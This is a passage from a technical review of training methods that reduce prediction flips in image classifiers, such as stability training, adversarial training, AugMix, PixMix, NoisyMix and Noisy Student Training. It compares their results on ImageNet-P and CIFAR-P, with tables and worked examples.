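Hendrycks and Dietterich measured flips directly in a ResNet-50 that they trained for five more passes through the data with stability training, trying three strengths of uniform noise and three penalty weights. The best model, which they chose using the benchmark's separate validation perturbations, had an mFR of 57%, compared with 58% for the original. If the gain was spread evenly over the ten perturbation types, it amounts to about one fewer flip per 700 comparisons. All nine combinations increased the average error on ImageNet-C, and stability training did not help even on the noise corruptions.

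The weights may have been too small, since Hendrycks and Dietterich tried none above 0.1, while Laermann and colleagues went up to 10. Laermann and colleagues also found that training on noise gave no noticeable benefit under geometric changes, which make up four of the ten ImageNet-P types. Neither explanation is certain, and the lack of benefit under geometric changes can't explain the poor results on noise.

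The penalty is also poorly matched to flips, as some invented outputs show.

| Clean output | Noisy output | Flip? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | no | 0.097 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | yes | 0.208 |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | no | 0.201 |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | yes | 0.0009 |

When the top class's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the label stays the same, but the penalty is over 200 times as large as for the flip between two nearly tied classes. Training with this penalty therefore mainly reduces large changes in probability. Images whose top two classes are nearly tied are the easiest to flip, and they can keep flipping with almost no penalty.

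### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the most harmful small change it can find instead of random noise. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le b} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each training image, an attack such as projected gradient descent searches for the pixel change $\delta$, no larger than $b$, that raises the label loss $L$ the most. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. The formula contains no explicit consistency penalty, but a network that labels every version within the limit correctly also gives them all the same label.

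Hendrycks and colleagues compared adversarial training with standard training on four CIFAR-10 networks. All values are percentages.

| Network | Clean error, standard | Clean error, adversarial | Mean FP, standard | Mean FP, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 6.1 | 18.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| DenseNet | 5.8 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| WideResNet | 5.2 | 17.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| ResNeXt | 4.3 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
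| Mean | 5.4 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Adversarial training roughly halved the prediction flips but more than tripled the errors on clean images. On average, it prevented about two flips per 100 comparisons and caused about twelve additional errors per 100 clean images, so for most uses the harm outweighs the benefit.

Many of the stable predictions must also be wrong. If the error rate on the slightly altered frames is close to the clean error, the adversarially trained networks give both frames the same wrong label in at least 15% of comparisons (17.3% minus 2.2%). For the standard networks, the minimum is about 1%.

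The typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 5.7 to 11.0 percentage points on clean images but shrank from 23.0 to 11.9 on corrupted ones. Training also typically takes about ten times as much compute, because every step includes an attack.

The attack used in adversarial training makes only small changes to pixel values. A one-pixel shift can change individual pixels by much more, so it is unclear why adversarial training should help with shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues report only the average over the ten perturbation types, and much of the gain may come from the noise perturbations. The loss of accuracy is avoidable, since their AugMix method, which combines data augmentation with a consistency loss, had fewer flips than adversarial training and a clean error of 5.1%.

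### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training teaches a network that an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but not that it should resemble the original photograph more than any other cat picture. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty for this purpose. For $m$ clean images $x_i$ and their attacked versions $\tilde x_i$, they minimised

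$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i),\, z(\tilde x_i)\big),$$

where $J$ is the label loss on both versions, $z$ is the list of logits, $D$ is a distance between two such lists and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

Adversarial logit pairing failed as a defence against attacks. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, but Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced a released model's accuracy to 0.6% by running the attack for more steps (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*).

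Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a public ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet with a loss that penalises changed outputs. On Tiny ImageNet-P, its mean flip probability was 41% lower than without this loss, and its mean top-5 distance was 40% lower. Robustness improved for noise, blur, weather and digital perturbations.

The two results are compatible because a network can be stable under nearly all small changes and still fail on the few that an attacker finds.

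The 41% figure is much more impressive than the one-point gain from stability training, but it's hard to interpret because Hendrycks and Dietterich give neither the model's absolute flip probability nor its clean error. The clean error matters because the results on CIFAR-10 show how much adversarial methods can reduce accuracy. They also do not test adversarial training without the pairing penalty on the same network, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

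### Reducing disagreement between phones

Cidon and colleagues applied stability training to real photographs and evaluated it with their instability measure. Instability is the share of images that a network labels correctly in at least one environment and incorrectly in at least one other, where an environment is, for example, a phone model or file format.

To find the causes, they varied one stage of the process at a time, always with the same MobileNetV2.

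| What differed | Instability (%) |
|---|---|
| Five phones photographing the same screen | 14–17 |
| Two programs converting the same raw files | 14.1 |
| Four file formats | 9.7 |
| Three JPEG quality settings | 7.6 |
| Five phones running the network on the same JPEG files | 0.64 |

Even the 0.64% seems to come from differences in how the phones decode JPEG files, because it disappeared with PNG files. The main causes therefore appear to be compression and the processing that turns raw sensor data into a picture. The table does not show how much each contributes, because the tests compare different numbers of versions. Cidon and colleagues also used two conversion programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, in place of the phones' own image processors, which they could not access.

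They then fine-tuned the network on Samsung photographs and measured instability between Samsung and iPhone pictures. Each Samsung photograph was paired with a partner image, and the penalty compared how the network processed the two. One version used the KL divergence between the two outputs, and the other used the distance between the two embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the network's last layer.

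| Partner image | Embedding distance (%) | KL divergence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone photograph of the same picture | 3.91 | 6.32 |
| One of a few iPhone photographs of the same class | 4.22 | 5.72 |
| Samsung photograph with altered colours, brightness and compression | 5.12 | 4.52 |
| Samsung photograph with Gaussian noise | 5.12 | 4.82 |
| None (fine-tuning without a penalty) | 7.22 | 6.62 |

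Cidon and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced instability by about 75%, to 3.91%, which implies a starting value of about 15.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning, without a penalty, reduced it to 7.22%. The best version with a penalty reduced it by a further 46%, but part of that may come from the iPhone photographs, which the ordinary version did not use. With artificially altered Samsung photographs, which need no second phone, the further reduction was 29% or 32%, depending on the penalty.

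The test set was also small, probably about 330 images, since all the percentages are close to multiples of 1/332. If so, 7.22% and 3.91% correspond to 24 and 13 unstable images, and 3.91% and 4.22% differ by one image. The photographs covered only five classes, mostly bottles and bags. Unlike adversarial training, the penalty slightly raised accuracy instead of reducing it.

### When the penalty falls but the flips remain

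A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a KL penalty of zero and never changes its prediction, but it is useless. The label loss normally prevents training from producing such a network. With 1,000 equally common classes, a constant output has an average label loss of at least $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If a useful network has a label loss of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.1, the constant network has a lower total loss only when the penalty weight exceeds about 59.

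Shrinking the logits is a more realistic danger. The next table shows a hypothetical network before and after dividing all its logits by ten. The first class is the correct one.

| | Clean logits | Noisy logits | Label loss | KL penalty | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 2.5, 3, 0 | 0.14 | 0.54 | yes |
| After | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.25, 0.3, 0 | 0.91 | 0.006 | yes |

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor almost removes the penalty here, but it keeps the order of the classes, so the prediction still flips. In the inequality from Kalita and Singh, the margin and the movement of the logits both shrink by that factor. The label loss rises because the correct class is now much less probable. At a penalty weight of 1, the original logits still give the lower total loss, but above about 1.4 the shrunken logits do.

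Kannan and colleagues found signs of this effect. They paired the logits of randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes, and were surprised that accuracy under attack still rose on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Suspecting that the penalty was making the logits smaller, they penalised the size of the logits directly. That gave 86.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Pairing can therefore appear to work even when the network learns nothing about which images belong together. However, shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves every predicted label unchanged, so it cannot explain the 41% fall in flips on Tiny ImageNet-P.

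A margin penalty can discourage shrinking the logits. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) combines a KL consistency loss with the penalty $\max(0, 1-\gamma)^2$, where the margin $\gamma$ is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. In the example, this penalty is zero for the clean logits, whose margin is 2, and 0.64 for the shrunken ones, whose margin is 0.2.

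On CIFAR-100, Khazem reports that the average margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64, while the size of the logits grew by only about 6%. The logits changed 28% less under slight noise. Accuracy was 75.5% with the label loss alone, 76.2% with the consistency loss added and 77.7% with both penalties. Training with both penalties took about twice the usual compute.

Wider margins and smaller movements should both make flips rarer, but Khazem does not report a flip rate. The averages don't show whether flips became rarer, because flips occur mostly on the images with the smallest margins. The paper also gives exactly the same average margins for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which may be a reporting error.

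Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Instant Video Models* how strong a consistency penalty for video can safely be. Their loss adds up each frame's distance from the correct output, plus $\lambda$ times the distance between each pair of neighbouring outputs. Moving one frame's output a distance $d$ away from the correct output adds $d$ to the first term. It can bring that output closer to each of its two neighbours by at most $d$, which lowers the second term by at most $2\lambda d$. If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, the decrease is always smaller than the increase, so the correct outputs still have the lowest loss.

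If the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds the number of frames minus one, the loss is lowest when the network repeats its first output for every frame. Dutson and colleagues confirmed this on clips of eight frames, where a weight of 8 made the output constant. With smaller weights, their best method for image enhancement reduced frame-to-frame variation by up to about 35% and produced better pictures than the original network. That method also used information from earlier frames, so the improvement was not due to the loss alone.

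The safe limit of 1/2 applies only if the accuracy and consistency terms use the same distance, derived from a norm. The usual classifier losses, cross-entropy and KL divergence, do not meet this condition, so engineers have to find a suitable weight by experiment, checking both clean error and flips.

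## Data augmentation and its measured effect on flips

The effect of a consistency loss depends on which versions of an image the engineer supplies. Stability training with plain noise improved the mFR on ImageNet-P by only one point. Applying such a loss to more varied copies made by data augmentation improved the mFR by about twenty points. Augmentation without a consistency loss has had mixed results, and some popular forms make flips more frequent.

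### Correct labels and matching labels

The main reason to expect ordinary augmentation to reduce flips is that it trains a network to give all copies of an image the same correct label. If the network learned to do this for every copy of every image, its predictions would never flip.

However, the label loss is computed on each copy separately, without comparing the predictions on different copies. Suppose there are only two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on one copy and 45% on another, while a second network gives it 63.6% on both. The total label loss over the two copies is 0.90 for each network, but only the first network changes its prediction between them.

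Predictions can also flip on new images despite augmentation. A ResNet-50 mislabels about a quarter of the ImageNet validation images, and the label loss does not train it to give two slightly different copies of such an image the same wrong label. For example, one-pixel shifts can still flip the predictions of models trained with random cropping.

Augmentation can also go wrong by changing what the picture shows. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example in the AugMix paper of a colour swap that can turn one class of bird into another. The network then learns a wrong label, a problem known as manifold intrusion.

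### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix builds each altered image in three steps:

1. It starts three chains from the original photograph. Each chain applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations in a row, such as rotating, translating, shearing or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels).
2. It draws three weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to one and averages the three results pixel by pixel. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which makes every possible combination equally likely.
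3. It draws a number $m$ from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and mixes the average with the original.

Writing $c_i$ for the operations in chain $i$, the result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

If the three altered versions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m = 0.4$, they make up 30%, 18% and 12% of the final image, and the original photograph makes up the other 40%.

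Averaging the outputs of several short chains of operations with the original image adds variety and usually keeps the original visible. A single long chain also adds variety, but can distort the image beyond recognition.

### The Jensen–Shannon loss

AugMix makes two altered images from every training photograph and compares the network's three outputs, $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $M$ as the average of the three, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

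$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\big),$$

and the full training loss is the label loss on the original photograph plus $\lambda$ times this divergence. The correct label enters only through the original. Unlike ordinary augmentation, AugMix with this loss never asks the network to match an altered copy to a label, only to match its outputs to one another.

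An example with three classes:

| Image | Output probabilities | KL divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.069 |
| One altered copy | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Another altered copy | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Average $M$ | 0.533, 0.367, 0.100 | |

The mean of the three divergences is 0.037. AugMix sets $\lambda$ to 12. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) uses the same value for other network designs, and *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) keeps it in a version that learns the strength of the operations. At that weight the penalty is 0.45, which is more than the label loss of 0.36 if the original image's top class is correct. As with stability training, a flip between two nearly tied classes adds almost nothing to the loss, even at this weight.

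The divergence between three outputs cannot exceed $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. For each class, $M$ is the average of three non-negative numbers, so it is at least a third of each. The ratio $p/M$ is therefore at most 3, and each KL term is at most $\ln 3$. The divergence reaches this limit when each output puts all its probability on a different class. Hendrycks and colleagues give the logarithm of the number of classes as the bound, which is also valid but much looser for ImageNet, at 6.9. The KL divergence between two outputs, which stability training uses, has no upper limit. The bound probably helps when the operations ruin a copy, since that copy can add only a limited amount to the loss.

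*Puzzle Mix* (2020) points out that the loss requires more computation, because the network has to process three images where other mixing methods need one. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with one altered copy worked less well than using two, and that a third copy added little.

### Results on ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix and with several alternatives. AutoAugment searches for the operations that give the best accuracy, while Random AutoAugment picks operations at random. Patch Uniform adds uniform noise to a random region of the image. Stylized ImageNet adds copies of the training photographs repainted in the style of artworks. The last column gives the flip rates converted back into flip probabilities.

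| Training | Clean error (%) | mFR | Mean FP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 57.2 | 7.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 55.0 | 7.4 |
| Random AutoAugment | 23.6 | 52.2 | 7.1 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 51.7 | 6.9 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5 | 45.3 | 5.7 |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 38.9 | 5.4 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 37.4 | 5.3 |

AugMix lowers the share of comparisons that flip from 7.8% to 5.3%, or from 2.3 flips to 1.6 in a 31-frame sequence. Better accuracy explains little of this drop. Networks with standard training flip about a third as often as they err, so we would expect a flip probability of about 7.3% at AugMix's clean error of 22.4%. Longer training does not explain AugMix's lead over AutoAugment either, since both networks trained for 180 passes through the data.

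AugMix's lead over Patch Uniform depends on how the flip rates are averaged. Its mFR is eight points lower, but it averages only 0.4 fewer flips per 100 comparisons. Patch Uniform does best on noise, where it lowers the flip rate for shot noise from 55 to 25, while AugMix lowers it to 41. mFR divides each flip rate by AlexNet's, and AlexNet flips so often under noise that these gains look small. Patch Uniform might well be the better choice for a camera that works mostly in the dark.

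Adding Stylized ImageNet to AugMix lowers the average error on ImageNet-C, measured relative to AlexNet's, from 68.4 to 64.9, but raises the mFR from 37.4 to 38.9. A method can therefore make a network more accurate on badly degraded images while making its predictions slightly less stable under small perturbations.

### Overlap between the operations and the test

Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image) from the list of operations, and used no noise or blur, to keep the ImageNet-C corruptions out of training. But they kept rotation and translation, which are both ImageNet-P perturbations, and shearing, which somewhat resembles another, tilt. Part of the gain in mFR could therefore come from training on perturbations that are the same as or similar to those in the test.

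Random AutoAugment is a useful comparison for AugMix because it applies the same operations without the mixing or the consistency loss.

| Perturbation | Standard | Random AutoAugment | AugMix | Reduction with AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 57 | 53 | 46 | 19 |
| Shot noise | 55 | 46 | 41 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 62 | 53 | 30 | 52 |
| Zoom blur | 65 | 63 | 47 | 28 |
| Snow | 66 | 59 | 38 | 42 |
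| Brightness | 65 | 57 | 46 | 29 |
| Translation | 43 | 42 | 25 | 42 |
| Rotation | 53 | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| Tilt | 57 | 54 | 35 | 39 |
| Scaling | 49 | 47 | 33 | 33 |

AugMix reduces flips by about 41% under translation and rotation, which are among the operations it applies in training. The average reduction is also about 41% for snow and the two blurs, which it does not apply. The similar reductions suggest that AugMix does not work mainly by training the classifier on the perturbations used in the test.

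The Random AutoAugment results also suggest that training on transformed images is not enough to make predictions stable. The network was trained on translated and rotated images with the correct labels, yet its flip rate fell by only one point under translation and five under rotation. The small drop under translation is less surprising because even the standard network was trained on random crops, which also shift the image.

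The large gain on motion blur may come partly from a less obvious overlap between the training images and the test perturbation. A motion-blurred picture is roughly an average of copies shifted along a line, and AugMix averages copies that its chains may have shifted, so training can include something close to motion blur even though no operation on the list blurs anything. Zoom blur is an average of copies at different scales. AugMix has no scaling operation, and its gain on zoom blur is only about half as large. This explanation is a guess from the pattern of results. If it is right, removing an operation from the list does not always remove its effect from the training images.

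### Cutout, CutMix and Mixup

Three other popular methods change images more drastically. Cutout blanks out a random square. CutMix fills the square with a piece of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. Mixup averages two whole images and their labels. Hendrycks and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10-P, averaging over four network designs:

| Training | Clean error (%) | Mean FP (%) |
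|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Cutout and CutMix make the networks more accurate but raise the flip probability for all four designs. AugMix lowers it to between 1.5% and 1.8% for every design.

Results by perturbation type show where the extra CutMix flips come from. *NoisyMix* lists raw flip probabilities for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-P, which average out as follows:

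| Training | Mean FP, two noise types (%) | Mean FP, eight other types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 2.7 |
| Mixup | 22 | 2.1 |
| CutMix | 62 | 2.5 |
| AugMix | 9 | 1.2 |
| NoisyMix | 6 | 1.0 |

CutMix produces slightly fewer flips than standard training on perturbations other than noise, but far more on noise. This raises its average flip rate above that of standard training, which is misleading for anyone whose images contain little noise. AugMix more than halves the flips in both columns.

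The noise figures are surprisingly high and raise the standard network's average over all ten types to 9.4%, more than twice the 4.3% in the AugMix tests. The gap is unlikely to come from a difference in networks, since a wide ResNet averaged 8.8% in the tests that produced the 9.4% figure. Perhaps the two groups used noise sequences of different strengths, which the benchmark allows. These percentages are safe to compare only within one set of tests.

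On ImageNet, Mixup's benefit is also limited to noise. In the NoisyMix tests, it lowers the standard network's mFR from 58.0 to 56.4, but when the two noise types are excluded, it raises the mFR slightly, from 57.8 to 58.7. Under translation, it raises the flip rate from 44 to 51.

### PixMix

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, mix training photographs with pictures unrelated to the classes. They collected 14,230 fractals (intricate computer-generated patterns) and 4,700 feature visualisations (images that strongly activate particular units of a neural network). They reasoned that such pictures add structure to the training images, while random noise adds only disorder.

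PixMix starts with either the original photograph or a copy altered by one operation, with equal probability. It then performs up to four rounds of mixing. In each round, it picks either a newly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection and combines it with the current image by weighted addition or multiplication. The result keeps the photograph's label. PixMix has no consistency loss, so the network processes only one version of each photograph at a time.

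On CIFAR-10-P, PixMix halved the flip probability of a wide ResNet from 3.4% to 1.7%, and on CIFAR-100-P it lowered it from 10.7% to 5.7%. On ImageNet-P, it lowered the mFR of a ResNet-50 from 58.0 to 51.1. Hendrycks and colleagues label all these figures "mFR", but the CIFAR values are raw flip probabilities and only the ImageNet values are relative to AlexNet, so the two sets can't be compared directly.

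PixMix is one of the few methods for which researchers measured flips with parts of the method removed. On CIFAR-100-P, mixing a photograph only with altered copies of itself lowered the flip probability from 10.7% to 6.4%. Adding the fractals and feature visualisations lowered it to 5.7%, so they account for 0.7 of the 5.0 percentage-point reduction. Using ordinary photographs from the web instead gave 6.3%, hardly better than using no outside pictures.

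Hendrycks and colleagues also tested methods that train on noise. Training with speckle noise lowered the mFR from 58.0 to 51.2, almost the same score as PixMix, but three quarters of that gain came from the two noise types in the test. EDSR, which passes training images through an image-processing network with randomly disturbed weights, reached 44.6 and improved the score on all ten perturbation types.

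Their own results contradict their claim that PixMix has the fewest flips of all the methods when the noise types are excluded. EDSR's flip rate averages 47 over the eight other types. For PixMix to have a lower average on those types and still have an mFR of 51.1, its flip rate under noise would have to average at least 68, compared with 58.5 for standard training. That is implausible, because PixMix makes far fewer errors than standard training on noisy images.

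### What the consistency loss contributes

The main AugMix ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, measures error on corrupted images, not flips. On CIFAR-10-C, a wide ResNet had an error of 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% when trained on images altered by random chains of operations. Adding the Jensen–Shannon loss to these chains lowered the error to 14.7%. Mixing the chains without the loss gave 13.1%, and the full method, which uses both, gave 11.2%. Most of the reduction in corruption error therefore comes from the altered images, and the loss lowers it by about two more points.

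*Puzzle Mix* drops the loss and combines pairs of AugMix images with its own mixing method. Its corruption error on CIFAR-100-C was 2.3 points lower than AugMix's. An engineer concerned only with corruption error could reasonably leave out the loss to save computing time.

Flips may be another matter. For the PixMix comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix without its loss, because the loss at least triples the memory each training step needs. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *IPMix*, also tested AugMix against a method of their own, which mixes fractals into whole images, patches and single pixels. The mFR values for a ResNet-50 in four sets of tests are:

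| Training | *AugMix* | *PIXMIX* | *IPMix* | *NoisyMix* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.2 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Cutout | – | 57.9 | 57.9 | – |
| CutMix | – | 60.3 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| Mixup | – | 54.3 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| AutoAugment | 51.7 | 54.2 | – | 56.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 55.0 | 54.4 | – | 54.4 |
| AugMix | 37.4 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 37.6 |
| PixMix | – | 51.1 | 50.8 | – |
| IPMix | – | – | 48.5 | – |
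| NoisyMix | – | – | – | 28.5 |

Most methods' scores vary by only a few points between papers, but AugMix has two scores near 37 and two near 52. PixMix beats AugMix by 1.6 points in the PixMix table, but the complete AugMix, which includes its loss, is more stable than PixMix by almost 14 points.

(One entry needs a caution. In the NoisyMix paper, the ten separate flip rates for Stylized ImageNet average 41.6, not the printed 54.4. The printed mean agrees with the other papers, so the separate rates are probably the mistake.)

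Compared with standard training in the same tests, AugMix lowers the mFR by 9% without its loss, about as much as Random AutoAugment does, and by 35% with it. This suggests that on ImageNet the loss produces most of the stability, although it adds little to corruption accuracy. Networks with similar corruption error can also differ widely in mFR. In the IPMix tests, the AugMix network of Huang and colleagues has a relative corruption error of 68.5, almost the same as the 68.4 in the original paper, but its mFR is 15 points higher.

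This comparison calls for caution because the networks with and without the loss also trained differently. The AugMix paper trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 180 passes through the data, whereas the PixMix paper started from an already trained network and continued for 90. A network that starts from ordinary training may keep some of its old instability.

The CIFAR results also suggest a smaller role for the loss. AugMix without the loss halved the flip probability of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-P, from 3.4% to 1.7%, while AugMix with the loss lowered that of a narrower ResNet by 62%, from 4.2% to 1.6%. So mixing alone seems to account for most of the reduction on small images with ten classes. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same ResNet-50 in the same way with and without the loss, and count flips on ImageNet-P.

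### NoisyMix

NoisyMix combines AugMix with Mixup and injected noise. It takes two training images $x$ and $x'$, mixes them in a random proportion $\lambda$, and disturbs the result:

$$\tilde x = (1+\sigma_1\,\xi_{\text{mult}})\odot\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x'\big) + \sigma_2\,\xi_{\text{add}}.$$

Here $\xi_{\text{mult}}$ and $\xi_{\text{add}}$ are random noise, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ set its strength, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. NoisyMix can apply the same operation to the values inside the network instead of the pixels. The training label mixes the two images' labels in the same proportion $\lambda$. A Jensen–Shannon loss compares the network's output for the mixed originals with its output for mixed AugMix copies of the same two images.

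NoisyMix has the lowest mFR in the comparison above, at 28.5. Converting this score with AlexNet's flip probabilities gives a flip rate of 3.7% of comparisons, about half the rate with standard training. Its clean accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 76.1% for standard training and 77.5% for AugMix.

NoisyMix uses noise in training, so its results on the noise perturbations partly reflect overlap with the test. Without those perturbations, *NoisyMix* reports scores of 57.8 for standard training, 37.2 for AugMix and 29.7 for NoisyMix. Most of NoisyMix's advantage remains, so overlap with the noise types is not the main explanation. Compared with AugMix, NoisyMix lowers the flip rate from 46 to 34 for brightness and from 55 to 42 for zoom blur, but leaves it at 30 for motion blur.

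It is unclear which ingredient reduces flips, because the NoisyMix ablation, like the AugMix one, measures accuracy on corrupted images rather than flips. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 64.0% with the AugMix images alone, to 66.9% with the consistency loss added, and to 71.9% with the full method. The ImageNet comparison also relies on publicly available models, which different groups trained in different ways.

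Fewer flips did not make the network's confidence reliable. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) measured an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 20.8 percentage points for a NoisyMix network on CIFAR-10-C. An additional training method reduced the error to 7.8 points while changing accuracy by only a quarter of a point. An engineer who uses confidence to decide which predictions to trust would need to check calibration separately from the flip rate.

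### Later augmentation methods

Huang and colleagues removed each part of IPMix in turn and measured flips. The full method had an mFR of 48.5 on ImageNet-P. Without patch mixing it was 49.1, without pixel mixing 49.5, and without the whole-image operations 49.6. The score varied by only about 0.15 between repeated runs, so the differences are probably real, but any two of the parts give most of the nine-point gain over standard training.

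They also counted flips on CIFAR-100-P for several methods with a wide ResNet, again labelling raw percentages "mFR". IPMix had 4.2%, TrivialAugment (which applies one random operation per image) 7.3%, AutoAugment 8.0% and Puzzle Mix 10.5%. Manifold Mixup, which mixes values inside the network, had 29.9%. Even allowing for the different datasets and networks, that figure is hard to reconcile with the NoisyMix tests on CIFAR-10-P, where Manifold Mixup lowered a ResNet-18's average from 9.4% to 7.4%.

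*LayerMix* (Ahmad, Morle and Rahimi, 2025) builds on earlier work that mixes fractals into images. PixMix and IPMix choose a new operation at every stage, which produces a huge variety of images. LayerMix chooses one operation per image and repeats it at every stage, and alters the fractals before mixing them in. The paper reports better prediction consistency and accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet.

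Other recent work focuses more on corruptions and calibration. *S²-FracMix* (2026) raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C to 53.8%, from 51.4% with the best earlier method in its comparison. *InstructMixup* (2026), which edits a prominent part of each image and keeps the original label, achieved a calibration error of 2.8% on CIFAR-100. Neither figure can replace a flip count, since Stylized ImageNet lowered AugMix's corruption error but raised its mFR.

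## Self-training, model size and extra data

Data augmentation makes new versions of labelled photographs, while self-training adds unlabelled ones. A trained model assigns pseudo-labels to the added photographs, and another model learns from them. The best-known version, Noisy Student Training, lowered the best published mFR on ImageNet-P from 27.8 to 12.2. That is a third of AugMix's score, but the score alone doesn't show what made the predictions stable, because the network is also far larger than AugMix's, trains on about a hundred times as many images and makes about half as many errors.

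### How Noisy Student Training works

Xie, Hovy and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from B0, with 5 million learned weights, to B7, with 66 million. They also built a larger member, L2, with 480 million. The method has six steps:

1. Train a teacher, at first an EfficientNet-B7, on the labelled ImageNet images.
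2. Take a large pool of other photographs. Xie and colleagues used JFT, Google's collection of about 300 million images, and ignored its labels. Their copy left out ImageNet's validation images, on which ImageNet-P is based.
3. Filter and balance the pool. A small EfficientNet-B0 predicts a class for every photograph, and only those with a confidence above 0.3 stay. Each class keeps its 130,000 most confident images, and smaller classes reach that number through random duplicates. This gives 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.
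4. Let the teacher compute a pseudo-label for each image, with all noise switched off. Xie and colleagues mostly used soft pseudo-labels, which keep the teacher's whole list of class probabilities instead of only the top class.
5. Train a student of equal or larger size on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, with noise switched on.
6. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 4.

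The student's noise comes from RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth. RandAugment applies two randomly chosen operations, such as rotation or a change of brightness, to each image. Dropout sets a random half of the values entering the last layer to zero, and stochastic depth skips some layers at random. In the final version of the paper, the first round used a B7 teacher and an L2 student, and the next two rounds used L2 for both. ImageNet accuracy was 87.6% after the first round, 88.1% after the second and 88.4% after the third.

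For $n$ labelled images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and $m$ unlabelled images $\tilde x_i$, the student's weights $\theta'$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f^{\text{noised}}(x_i,\theta')\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(\tilde y_i, f^{\text{noised}}(\tilde x_i,\theta')\big), \qquad \tilde y_i = f(\tilde x_i,\theta_*).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $\theta_*$ are the teacher's fixed weights, and "noised" means that augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth are active. The first part is the usual label loss, and the second compares the student's predictions with the teacher's. The formula gives the two parts equal weight, but Xie and colleagues describe pooling the labelled and unlabelled images and averaging the loss over all of them. They used 14 unlabelled images per labelled one in the first two rounds, so the pseudo-labelled images would have about 93%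 of the weight in that average.

### Why noise on the student should reduce flips

With soft pseudo-labels, the second part of the loss has the same form as the penalty in stability training. Both are the cross-entropy between an output for the clean image and an output for an altered copy.

In self-training, unlike ordinary consistency training, the target comes from a separate network that has finished training, so the student can't lower the loss by changing the target. A student that gave every image the same output would match the teacher badly. Xie and colleagues argue that consistency training works less well on ImageNet because a half-trained network supplies its own targets. In their account, these early targets are low-confidence and push the network towards low-confidence predictions.

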